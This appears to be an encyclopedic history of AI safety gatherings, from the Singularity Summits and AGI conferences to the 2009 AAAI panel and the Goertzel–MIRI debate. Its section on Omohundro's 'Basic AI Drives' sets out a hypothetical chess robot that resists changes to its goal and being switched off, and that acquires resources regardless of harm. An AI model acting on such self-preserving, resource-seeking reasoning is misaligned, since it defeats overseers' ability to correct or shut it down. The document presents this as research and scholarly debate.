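# Conferences and convenings that shaped the AI safety field

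## What kinds of gathering has the AI safety field held, and how could a gathering change a field?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. Since 2006, people in the field have used conferences, workshops and summits to find one another, agree on problems and win over established researchers. Most of the early organisers cared chiefly about AI existential safety, which *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) defines as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity as grave as extinction, or graver. The central technical problem is alignment, or getting an AI system to behave according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

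For years hardly anyone worked on AI safety. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) attributes almost all of the field's work in 2014 to two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which together spent $1.75 million that year. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme in AI safety, with total spending of perhaps $6.6 million, but the largest research group, MIRI, still had only seven research fellows. (The count leaves out computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as software verification, for other reasons.) People who took up the subject in those years usually had no colleagues nearby who shared their interest and no easy way to learn how many established researchers privately agreed with them, and holding a meeting was a simple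 way to address both problems.

### Six kinds of gathering

A public conference is open to anyone who buys a ticket and consists mostly of talks. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, ran one such series, the Singularity Summits, from 2006 to 2012. An academic conference selects papers and publishes them in proceedings. Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", which argues that almost any goal-seeking system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, appeared in 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do). At a small research workshop, a few people work together for several days. MIRI held a series of these between 2012 and 2016 on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason, make decisions and trust its own successors.

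Organisers of an invitation-only consensus meeting hope to leave with a text that the participants endorse together. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, held the best-known early one in Puerto Rico in January 2015. A co-located workshop is a small meeting on one subject within a large conference, whose organisers decide whether to accept the workshop. Nate Soares and colleagues published "Corrigibility", a paper on building systems that their overseers can correct and switch off, at a workshop at the 2015 conference of the AAAI, the main American association for AI research. A community conference, such as EA Global for effective altruism, serves the members of a movement. Effective altruists try to do the most good with the money and time they have, and their movement has supplied AI safety with many of its people and funds.

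Some meetings fit more than one category. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists a two-day event at Carnegie Mellon University in 2016, with a technical workshop on the first day and, on the second, a public meeting co-sponsored by the White House science office. The government summits held since 2023 are also consensus meetings, but the parties to the agreement are national delegations.

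| Date | Gathering | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Singularity Summits | Public conference |
| 2008 | First AGI conference | Academic conference |
| 2012–2016 | MIRI workshops | Small research workshop |
| 2–5 January 2015 | FLI conference, Puerto Rico | Invitation-only consensus meeting |
| January 2015 onward | Safety workshops at AAAI, later at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML | Co-located workshop |
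| August 2015 onward | EA Global | Community conference |
| 27–28 June 2016 | Workshop on Safety and Control for AI, Carnegie Mellon | Research workshop and public meeting |
| 5–8 January 2017 | FLI conference, Asilomar, California | Invitation-only consensus meeting |
| October 2023 onward | International Dialogues on AI Safety | Invitation-only consensus meeting |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Consensus meeting of governments |
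| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Consensus meeting of governments |
| February 2025 | First conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Paris | Academic conference |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Consensus meeting of governments |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Consensus meeting of governments |

### How a meeting could matter

In *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms*, the management scholars Lampel and Meyer (2008) use the term "field-configuring events" for gatherings that shape a profession or an industry. These are short meetings where people from different backgrounds talk face to face, watch ceremonies, make sense of events together and gain reputations they can use elsewhere. Some have a strong mandate, because influential people in the field grant them formal authority, while those with a weak mandate serve mainly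 as places to network. Until governments took an interest in 2023, AI safety meetings had no formal authority over AI researchers, so they could influence the field only through the people who attended. Lampel and Meyer also warn that organisers often fail to achieve what they planned, and that other meetings sometimes redirect a field by accident.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, interviewed the sociologist Scott Frickel about how intellectual movements succeed (Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Frickel and Neil Gross had proposed in 2005 that a movement does better when high-status researchers are unhappy with their discipline, when it can get money and jobs, when its members have places for sustained contact with possible recruits, and when they describe their ideas in terms that matter to people already in the discipline. Frickel thought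 it "largely mistaken" to believe that the best new ideas drive science by themselves. These propositions came from case studies, and nobody had tested them across a large sample of movements. They still suggest where to look for a meeting's effects, since a meeting can plausibly help with all four conditions.

First, a gathering can match collaborators. For example, a logician in Warsaw might have half a proof about agents that trust their successors, and a programmer in Toronto might have the missing step, with neither having published anything. After four days at a shared whiteboard, they could go on to write a paper together. Frickel and Gross's condition was *sustained* contact, so a long workshop, or a yearly conference to which the same people return, should do this better than an afternoon of talks.

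A gathering can also create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a class in which each student may already know that the instructor will be late, but only an announcement to the whole class makes that common knowledge. Suppose forty AI professors each suspect that advanced AI could be dangerous, but keep quiet because they expect the other thirty-nine to laugh. Each might learn from a mailed survey that most are worried, but would still be unsure whether the others had read it or believed it. If a respected colleague instead asks for a show of hands in a full room and thirty-five go up, everyone there can see that most are worried and that the others now know it too.

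Experiments give this some support. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed people videos in which two characters both learned of an event, such as a coffee spill. When the two had seen it in plain view of each other, 89.5% of participants accepted that they could hold beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth, compared with 17.5% when each had seen it privately. This is evidence about how people reason, but it doesn't show that they then behave differently. CASBS, a behavioural science centre at Stanford, describes a field study that comes closer. A researcher named Arias found that a radio soap opera changed listeners' attitudes to violence against women when it played over a village loudspeaker or in community meetings, but had no significant effect when people heard it alone at home on a CD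 player.

People in AI safety have applied this argument to their own subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who notice smoke try to look calm while they check on others, who are also trying to look calm. He argued that a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially safe to react, and he expected no equivalent for AGI. Grace (2021) disputed this theory, partly because people often ignore real fire alarms. If Grace is right, common knowledge may be less decisive than the argument implies, and concern may spread gradually as evidence and discussion build up. Even if Yudkowsky is right, a conference is a weak alarm because it reaches only the people in the room. Many of these meetings also apply the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it,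 and this is one good reason to publish a signed letter afterwards.

Meetings can also help a field agree on a list of research problems. Twenty people with different ideas of what "safe AI" would mean might settle on five written questions. A doctoral student who was not there can then choose one, and a supervisor can see that other people want it answered. Lampel and Meyer expect this sort of work, such as agreeing on vocabulary and standards, mostly while a field is young. The risk is that a list drawn up by whoever happened to attend leads students to work on the wrong questions.

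A gathering can also make a field more respectable. If a young lecturer tells a sceptical head of department about a plan to study AI risk, the head will take it more seriously on hearing that the author of the department's textbook spoke at a conference on the subject last month. The textbook author's standing lends the plan credibility even though the arguments for it haven't changed, which is why organisers work so hard to get a few famous people to take part.

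A simpler way for a gathering to change a field is to put funders beside researchers. A foundation officer with no technical training might sit next to a computer scientist at dinner, hear about a project too odd for the usual grant panels, and ask for a two-page proposal by Friday. In a field spending under $2 million a year, one such conversation could shift a noticeable share of the total.

Last, people at a gathering may commit themselves in public. Suppose a company's research director signs a principle against cutting corners on safety to beat a rival, and three years later the company rushes out a product. A reporter can then embarrass the director by quoting the principle, which wouldn't be possible if the director had only held that opinion privately. But the principle has to be specific enough for the reporter to tell whether the company broke it, and a text that a hundred people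 will sign tends to be vague.

### Outputs, outcomes and the counterfactual effect

Organisers naturally count letters, papers and grants because they are easy to count. Evaluators call these direct products outputs and distinguish them from outcomes, which are changes in what people do. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice* gives the example of a school mathematics programme. Its outputs include the number of teachers trained and textbooks delivered. In the short term, the outcome is that teachers use the new methods, followed later by better test scores and eventually by higher earnings for graduates. For an AI safety conference, the open letter is an output, and the outcome that matters is that people work on different things or work differently afterwards.

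Outputs and outcomes can be hard to tell apart in practice. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024) points out that some definitions count early changes, such as what people learned on a training course, as outputs. Grants are also hard to classify, because a grant is the product of a decision and also pays for someone to change their work. Timing helps to separate the two. AI Impacts assumed that researchers who won FLI's 2015 grants spent none of the money that year, 37% of it in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. On that assumption, anyone who judged the grants at the end of 2015 would have seen the output but none of the work it funded.

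Even a real change in people's work need not be the meeting's doing. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had nobody held the meeting. The World Bank writes it as

α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

Let Y be the number of researchers working on AI safety two years after the meeting. The first term is Y with the meeting (P = 1), which one can at least try to count. The second is Y at the same date without the meeting (P = 0), which nobody can observe. The meeting may also change the timing or quality of a result. The OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) counts a result as additional if it is larger, better or quicker than it would otherwise have been, or reaches different people. If a letter published in January would otherwise have come out in June, the meeting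 brought it forward by five months.

Evaluators usually estimate the missing term from a comparison group, and the choice of group can reverse the result. *Counterfactual Impact Evaluation* (Caliendo, 2018) gives the example of an invented job-training scheme. Employment rises from 60% to 75% among the trainees and from 74% to 78% in the general population. Comparing the trainees before and after the scheme suggests that it raised their employment by 15 percentage points. Comparing them with the general population afterwards suggests that it lowered their employment by 3 points. Subtracting the population's rise from the trainees' rise gives a gain of 11 points.

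That last method works only if both groups would have changed in parallel without the scheme, which is hard to believe for a conference. Organisers invite people they think are open to the subject, and those who accept are more curious than those who decline. Because of this selection, a professor who flew to Puerto Rico in January 2015 may already have been moving toward a new research topic. Comparing attendees like this with professors who stayed at home would then attribute to the conference a change that would have happened anyway.

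Other events in the same months make a gathering's effect even harder to isolate, and Puerto Rico is the clearest example. In the year before that conference, by the dates in Timelines Wiki, Google bought the AI company DeepMind and set up an AI ethics board, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. The last two came within about ten weeks of the conference. Soares, then at MIRI, later called the conference the turning point at which top academics began to focus on AI risk. Burden and colleagues, in a history of the same period, attribute the field's growth after 2014 to Bostrom's book and the success of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and don't credit meetings. AI Impacts also date the growth from the book, but say that FLI's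 grants led to the spread of smaller technical projects in 2016. These accounts can all be partly true, and the order of events can't show how much each factor contributed.

A field's growth can also lead to more conferences, because there are more people to invite and more money for venues. Lampel and Meyer describe such events as both products and drivers of their fields, so a rising number of AI safety conferences is poor evidence that conferences made the field grow.

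The best way to avoid these problems is to use a natural experiment, an accident such as a cancelled conference that lets researchers compare people who lost their chance to meet with similar people who did not. Without one, researchers can check only smaller claims, such as whether two coauthors first met at a workshop or whether a donor decided on a grant during the week of the conference.

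## What did the Singularity Summits of 2006 to 2012 achieve?

The Singularity Summits are the oldest gatherings in this history. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, started them in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near*, and the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. According to the dates in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Thiel began supporting the institute on a large scale only the winter before, when he matched $100,000 in donations from others and joined its board of advisers. *Singularity Institute* (2011), an old copy of a Wikipedia article, lists organising a summit at Stanford University among the stated purposes of that money.

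The first summit was a free, one-day event at Stanford on 13 May 2006. michaelroyames (2006), who posted it on a listings site, said there were about 1,800 seats, and *Singularity Institute* puts attendance at 1,300. The institute now counts itself among the founders, but at the time its director, Tyler Emerson, wrote to the blog that had published Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* to say that this was a Stanford event, organised by the university's Symbolic Systems Program and co-sponsored by the institute. Stanford's name probably did more to make the subject respectable than a little-known charity's could have.

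The speakers used "singularity" in different senses. In a press release that Yudkowsky forwarded to a mailing list (*Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, 2006), Kurzweil describes a period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by 2029. Yudkowsky, the institute's research fellow, meant an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design and so gets better at improving it further. The listing by michaelroyames uses a third sense, a point past which present models of the future stop being reliable.

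The right topics for a conference on the singularity depend on which meaning of the word is used. In Kurzweil's view, many technologies are accelerating together, so talks on genomics, robots and ageing are all relevant. For someone who expects an intelligence explosion, nearly everything depends on what the first self-improving AI is built to pursue, and a talk on regrowing tissue is irrelevant. The organisers knew about this confusion, since Yudkowsky gave a talk on the "three major schools of thought" at the second summit.

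### Growth, money and programme

From 2007 the summit usually ran for two days, and from 2009 it alternated between New York and the Bay Area. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, over 800 people usually attended. The best guide to the finances is Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an outsider's reading of the institute's tax filings.

| Date | Place | Attendance and money |
|---|---|---|
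| 13 May 2006 | Stanford | About 1,300 people; free |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | Cost $101,577; free |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | First year of registration fees and sponsors |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | More than 800 people; $498 for a weekend ticket |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | Reportedly the largest up to then; first surplus |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | No figures |
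| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | No figures |

Tickets for the 2009 summit brought in at most just under $400,000, based on figures from Forbes (2009). That assumes all 800 people paid full price, and speakers and reporters don't usually pay. Reinhart found that costs rose every year and that fees and sponsorship kept pace. The institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that the summit was slightly revenue-positive (Karnofsky, 2011). The whole institute was spending around $500,000 a year at the time. So the summit roughly covered its costs and did not fund much else.

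The programme moved away from AI risk over the years. The 2006 press release lists a question for each of nine speakers, and seven concern danger or control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was to ask whether superintelligence would help reduce existential risks, and Kurzweil was to ask how humans would stay in charge. In 2007 Yudkowsky spoke on "The Challenge of Friendly AI" (the institute's term for AI that reliably benefits people), and Steve Omohundro spoke on self-improving AI a year before publishing "The Basic AI Drives". But none of the 15 session titles MIRI lists for 2008 is about AI risk. Of the 24 listed for 2011, only Yudkowsky's "Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence" is plainly about it. The others range from a history of Bayes' theorem to a Russian project called "Immortality 2045".

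Titles are a crude measure, since a talk about brains may have touched on danger, but one observer's recollection supports the same conclusion. In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox (2013) called the summit "always off-topic" for the institute and recalled that even the institute's own speakers would stray into rationality and the scientific process.

### Donors, recruits and publicity

Reinhart argued at the time that the summits were worthwhile because *Time*, the *Guardian* and *Popular Science* had covered them, recordings had reached hundreds of thousands of viewers online, and attendees had met people who could fund or do the work. Reinhart's more interesting argument was that the more often the public heard these ideas in respectable coverage, the less an expert who wanted to help would have to fear social condemnation. This is the respectability effect again, and it's plausible, but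 attendance and press coverage don't show whether it happened. Reinhart admitted that the benefits of a conference mostly come later and are hard to evaluate.

A donor survey suggests that the summits introduced fewer large donors to MIRI than Yudkowsky's blog posts did. For its *2013 in Review* (2014), MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came into contact with it. Of about 35 who answered, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, and four named his Harry Potter fan fiction. Even if the remaining ten or so had all first met the institute at a summit, the blog posts would have brought in twice as many. However, the survey took place after MIRI had sold the summit and changed direction, so donors who liked the old programme may already have left. Someone who first read a blog post could also have decided to give at a summit.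 MIRI also noted that some supporters had bought tickets instead of donating, or had donated less because of the ticket, so part of the summit's income would have reached the institute anyway.

The two best-known donors also provide little evidence that the summits attracted funding. Thiel was giving before the first summit, and Emerson attributed his involvement partly to admiration for Yudkowsky's work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spoke in 2011 and 2012, but according to Timelines he was already matching other people's gifts in December 2010. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had not found one.

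Karnofsky is a useful test case because he later led Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He had learned about the subject from the same two blogs and from talking to the institute's president, Michael Vassar. He planned to attend that year's summit and encouraged others to go, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. The following February he told its staff that many impressive people spoke at the summit but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. In January 2012 he still held to what he had written in 2010, so the summit had not changed his mind about the organisers.

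The summits may not have been the institute's main source of recruits. Timelines quotes the institute's own account of 2009, which says many participants in its visiting fellows programme had found the institute through Less Wrong. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, explained in a comment on Fox's essay that when the institute wrote about high technology, it wasn't finding enough people who could think sensibly about the future, so Yudkowsky turned to building a community around good reasoning. The summit did have one modest by-product for research, a list of open questions that participants contributed at a workshop after the 2011 meeting. According to *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the list began with how hard it would be to create Friendly AI.

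### The DeepMind founders and Thiel

One effect of the summit, possibly its largest, had little to do with the institute's plans. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, spoke at the summit in August of that year. Hassabis talked about combining neuroscience and machine learning as a route to AGI. Legg talked about measuring intelligence and sat on a panel with Yudkowsky.

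According to Business Insider, which was retelling a *New York Times* report, Hassabis met Thiel at a party at Thiel's home. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, Hassabis talked about the game instead of pitching the company. He said the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to see the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. The history *DeepMind and Google* gives his share as £1.4 million of the £2 million raised, about the same sum at the exchange rates of the time.

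The summit probably played a part in this, but the evidence is circumstantial. Two of the founders were speaking in San Francisco at a conference Thiel had helped start, which would have been the natural occasion for an invitation, but the story itself is about a party. Hassabis also said he had prepared for the meeting for a year. He was evidently determined to reach Thiel, and might have done so a few months later without the summit.

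The investment also fitted Thiel's views better than the institute's. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel said at the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. The New Atlantis reported that he and Yudkowsky both talked of saving the world on a panel at the same event. Yudkowsky was worried about badly designed AI and Thiel about economic decline, and a faster route to AGI helps only with economic decline.

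So a charity that warned about AGI had probably helped a company trying to build it find its first large investor. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014. Tallinn also invested, though he said in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he had missed the first round and ended up with about 1%. People who believe DeepMind brought AGI closer before anyone knew how to control it will think the introduction harmed safety, while others will be glad that some of the first people to pursue AGI were founders who had at least shared a stage with Yudkowsky.

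### Salt Lake City and the sale

In June 2011 the institute held a smaller summit in Salt Lake City with a local partner, Robert Brazell. Cannon (2011) described the day in *Singularity Institute Summit in Salt Lake City*. He enjoyed it, and most of it was about medicine. One speaker had regrown a fingertip, another bred cancer-resistant mice, and Aubrey de Grey argued for repairing the damage of ageing. Tallinn talked about shifting probability from bad futures to good ones, and Kurzweil appeared by video link. Attendance was lower than the organisers had expected, and they apparently lost money. The summit's brand was evidently not enough to attract a large audience by itself. Cannon partly blamed poor publicity, because he knew the area's transhumanists well and still heard of the event only a few days beforehand. He also thought it needed local sponsors.

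Eighteen months later the institute stopped running conferences. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a school for executives and entrepreneurs that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the summit, the Singularity Institute's name and the domain singularity.org. Its chief executive, Rob Nail, wanted material for its courses and a larger network, and planned to expand the summit to cover subjects such as energy, medicine and design. Muehlhauser gave two reasons for selling. The meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, so a new name would end the confusion between the two organisations, and the money would help the institute hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists as it turned to technical research. The price is not public, but MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, from around the middle of 2015, mentions that the payments had recently ended.

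The institute's supporters seem to have been relieved that the summit was gone. One donor, commenting on Fox's essay, had found it bizarre to give stage time to people who didn't really agree with the institute, and now expected to give more. A little over a year after the sale, MIRI reported that it had no plans to sell tickets to a new conference, and that it still found it very hard to win donors who had not already spent a long time with ideas like existential risk or effective altruism. A general audience of technology enthusiasts was therefore less useful to it than the attendance figures suggest. Timelines says that Singularity University did not keep up the summit's original tradition, and that EA Global later inherited some of it. Amy Willey Labenz, executive producer of the summits from 2010 to 2012, went on to organise EA Global in some years.

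The summits may also have put academics off. The 2011 programme included both the institute's research problems and a plan for immortality by 2045. Fox described the speakers as "geek heroes" whose presence tacitly endorsed the institute's seriousness, if not its views, but he also counted "singularity" among the taboo words that the new name removed. It is unknown how many researchers stayed away because of the association, and academics of the period had other reasons to be sceptical. Well-known scientists still accepted invitations, including Douglas Hofstadter, Christof Koch and Peter Norvig. Norvig spoke in 2007, and the 2009 edition of the standard AI textbook he wrote with Stuart Russell was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky, though the summit may have had nothing to do with this.

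The evidence on donors and recruits favours the sale, since Yudkowsky's writing did more to attract them and didn't need a venue or celebrity speakers. The strongest remaining argument for the summits is that they may have brought future collaborators together. Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark both spoke in New York in October 2011, and in 2014 they were among the five founders of FLI, which went on to organise the Puerto Rico conference. Appearing on the same programme doesn't prove that they became allies there, but someone could ask them.

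## How did AI risk enter academic meetings before 2015?

While the Singularity Summits drew paying audiences, a few people were trying to get AI risk onto the programmes of research conferences. The AAAI had already held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005, but Hibbard points out in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that it dealt almost entirely with systems that reason by logical rules, not systems that learn. People trying to build AGI set up the first regular venue for discussing the broader risks of AI.

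### The AGI conferences

Ben Goertzel, who ran an AGI company called Novamente, organised a small workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in May 2006. Eleven months later he posted *Announcement* (Goertzel, 2007) to invite people to a larger conference at the University of Memphis in March 2008. He hoped the conference would help turn AGI into a coherent research field. The organisers expected about 100 researchers, mostly with doctorates.

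The organizers of the AGI conferences thought AI research had drifted from its original aim of building thinking machines. When that proved too hard, researchers had turned to narrower tasks. To people trained after that turn, a conference on human-level AI probably sounded like a repeat of the field's early promises. The programme gave them other reasons for caution. AGI-08 ended with a workshop on social and ethical implications, where Hugo de Garis spoke on "The Artilect War" and J. Storrs Hall on "Engineering Utopia". The following year, the call for papers for AGI-09's workshop, *The Future of AI*, included the question of whether people would have a moral duty to obey machines wiser than themselves.

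Mainstream AI always had some contact with the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) conferences. Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang (2013), in *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, note that the AAAI had cooperated with the series since 2008, and that the 2013 meeting in Beijing was held in the same location as IJCAI, the main international AI conference. Google hosted AGI-11 in Mountain View, California, and Peter Norvig helped to open it. More than 200 people attended, according to a report by Goertzel quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published*. Goertzel, who had an interest in the meeting's reputation as the founder, wrote that it had less of a "wild-eyed maverick feel" than earlier ones.

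### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives" in a ten-minute talk at the Memphis workshop. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is still a good short version of the argument. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. His argument was meant to apply whatever the goal was and however engineers had built the system, so he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

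Such a robot has a reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm will help it in every later game. But a careless change to its code might alter its goal, and all its future behaviour would then serve a different goal. So it also has a reason to study itself closely and to state its goal explicitly. Omohundro expected it to do so as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is.

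Omohundro's reason came from economics. The expected utility theorem says that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising its average utility, weighted by how probable it thinks each outcome is. An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources. Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive in circles, burning fuel, and never end up better off. Competitors exploit only the inconsistencies they find, but a machine that can inspect its own design could look for all of them and remove them.

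The robot's goal also leads to more worrying drives. The robot judges any proposed change to its goal by its current goal, and it would play less chess if it stopped caring about chess, so it resists the change. It also resists being switched off, because then it would play no chess at all. It tries to get more computers and energy because they would help it play better, and its goal includes no concern for whom it hurts in the process.

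In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), drives are tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This is a claim about what happens by default, and Omohundro listed exceptions even to that. An agent might rewrite its goal to include costly revenge, for example, and show the new goal to an enemy as a deterrent. (He credited this one to Carl Shulman, later a researcher at the Singularity Institute.)

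Audiences reacted badly to Omohundro's argument. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled people standing up, red in the face, to shout that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Burden and colleagues make a serious objection of this kind. They observe that humans are the most generally intelligent species known and are not obviously maximising any utility function, so human-level intelligence doesn't require maximising one. Mark Waser, a regular speaker at the AGI conferences, argued that intelligent behaviour tends toward ethical behaviour. Hibbard objected more narrowly that taking resources from people is attractive only if it raises the agent's utility, which it wouldn't if the utility function depended in the right way on human health and well-being.

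Hibbard's complaint is compatible with Omohundro's conclusion that designers must choose goals carefully. The objection from human irrationality is more serious, because it weakens the claim that AI systems of any design will converge on the same behaviour. But the chess robot would have a reason to avoid the off switch even if it were far from perfectly rational, as long as it could plan ahead and knew that the switch existed.

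The argument became one of the foundations of the field. Nick Bostrom developed it into "instrumental convergence", the thesis that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. It is harder to judge how much the Memphis conference contributed, because Omohundro had already made the paper public on his website in November 2007. The conference did give him published proceedings that other academics could cite. It also gave him some early critics, and he revised the paper after comments from attendees.

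### The AAAI panel

The same year, the AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The AAAI asked the panel to report on the "myths and potential realities" behind anxieties about AI, and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines or policies to constrain autonomous systems. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. The members were all established figures, none of whom worked at the Singularity Institute or FHI.

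The members split into three groups. One looked at the pace of AI and fears of losing control, another at shorter-term problems such as privacy and AI-driven malware, and the last at law and ethics. After several months of email and phone calls, 19 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. The chairs chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research, but the AI panel felt no such urgency. The chairs noted that many AI researchers found their field's progress disappointing.

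*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the chairs' interim report, described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group on control suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to nearer problems. However, the panel agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some members also wanted work to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely.

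The judgement of 25 leading researchers is evidence, but the interim report gives almost no reasons for it beyond the field's slow and steady progress. It is odd to reassure the public that something is improbable while asking for research to work out what it is. The chairs presented the worry as coming from futurists, novelists and film-makers. They did not mention Omohundro's argument, which requires a capable system with a goal but not an intelligence explosion. It had appeared a year earlier in the proceedings of a conference held with the AAAI's cooperation.

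The panel's most lasting result was a Stanford programme that commissions a report on AI and society every five years. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the programme to the 2009 meeting. He includes loss of control in his list of topics and asks what research would help people understand and address the danger. Horvitz still thought the fears might be unwarranted and worried that they could slow useful research, but he now treated the matter as a question for study, a small move from the reassurance of 2009.

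### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

AGI builders had heard much more of the argument than the AAAI panel had, but most of them still rejected its strong form. Goertzel explained why in an October 2010 essay, which is on the website of IEET, a technology think tank. He had ties to the Singularity Institute, which had helped fund his open-source AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008 and for a while had given him the title of director of research. He wrote the essay after commenters on his blog told him that building AGI without a proof of safety amounted to killing everyone, with one comparing it to the Holocaust.

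Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. What he called the institute's "Scary Idea" was the stronger claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will *probably* end the human race. He complained that he could not find the argument set out anywhere, so he reconstructed it from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to care about people.
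- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into disregarding them.
- An AGI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it (a "hard takeoff").
- A hard takeoff that does not begin from a provably safe design will very probably end with a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first premise reasonably plausible. He doubted the second because human values have changed over the centuries and survived. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after AI had gradually approached the level of a very intelligent human, which would give people time to notice. He saw no way to estimate the probability in the last premise before anyone had experimented with early systems. He also doubted that provable safety was achievable, since nobody can state "safe" as a precise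 mathematical goal and any practical AGI would be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed instead to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and then decide collectively whether to go further.

Readers who defended the institute's position replied that Goertzel had misread the premise about values. They argued that installing values correctly is harder than keeping them from drifting afterwards, and that most AGI programmers underestimate this difficulty. They also drew a comparison with ordinary software, where untested behaviour nearly always contains bugs. An AGI's concern for human life would be no exception, they argued, and an AGI that could rewrite itself might not allow a second attempt. Another reader took up Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument, saying that if nobody could link to a clear, complete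 statement of it, the institute should make writing one a high priority.

Goertzel's best point was that an outcome can be frightening and possible without being probable. But his own plan is weak where it relies on humanity pausing if the early systems look dangerous, because he wrote in the same essay that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress.

Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, continued the debate in January 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). One reader was puzzled that Goertzel thought it almost obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, yet did not share the institute's alarm. By this stage the two sides disagreed mainly about probabilities and about whether theory or experiment should come first.

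### Agents that tamper with their rewards

Goertzel continued to give his critics a platform at the 2011 conference, where he introduced the ethics session. AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) lists eight talks in 80 minutes. Anna Salamon and Shulman of the Singularity Institute gave two of them, and Waser gave another that called his own approach "simpler, safer, and wiser" than Friendly AI. The more important change was in the main proceedings, where about five of the 51 papers listed in dblp's *AGI 2011* concern how an AI's goals could go wrong or how to choose them well. Two of these, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, open the volume and, unlike Omohundro's paper, use the formal mathematics of rational agents.

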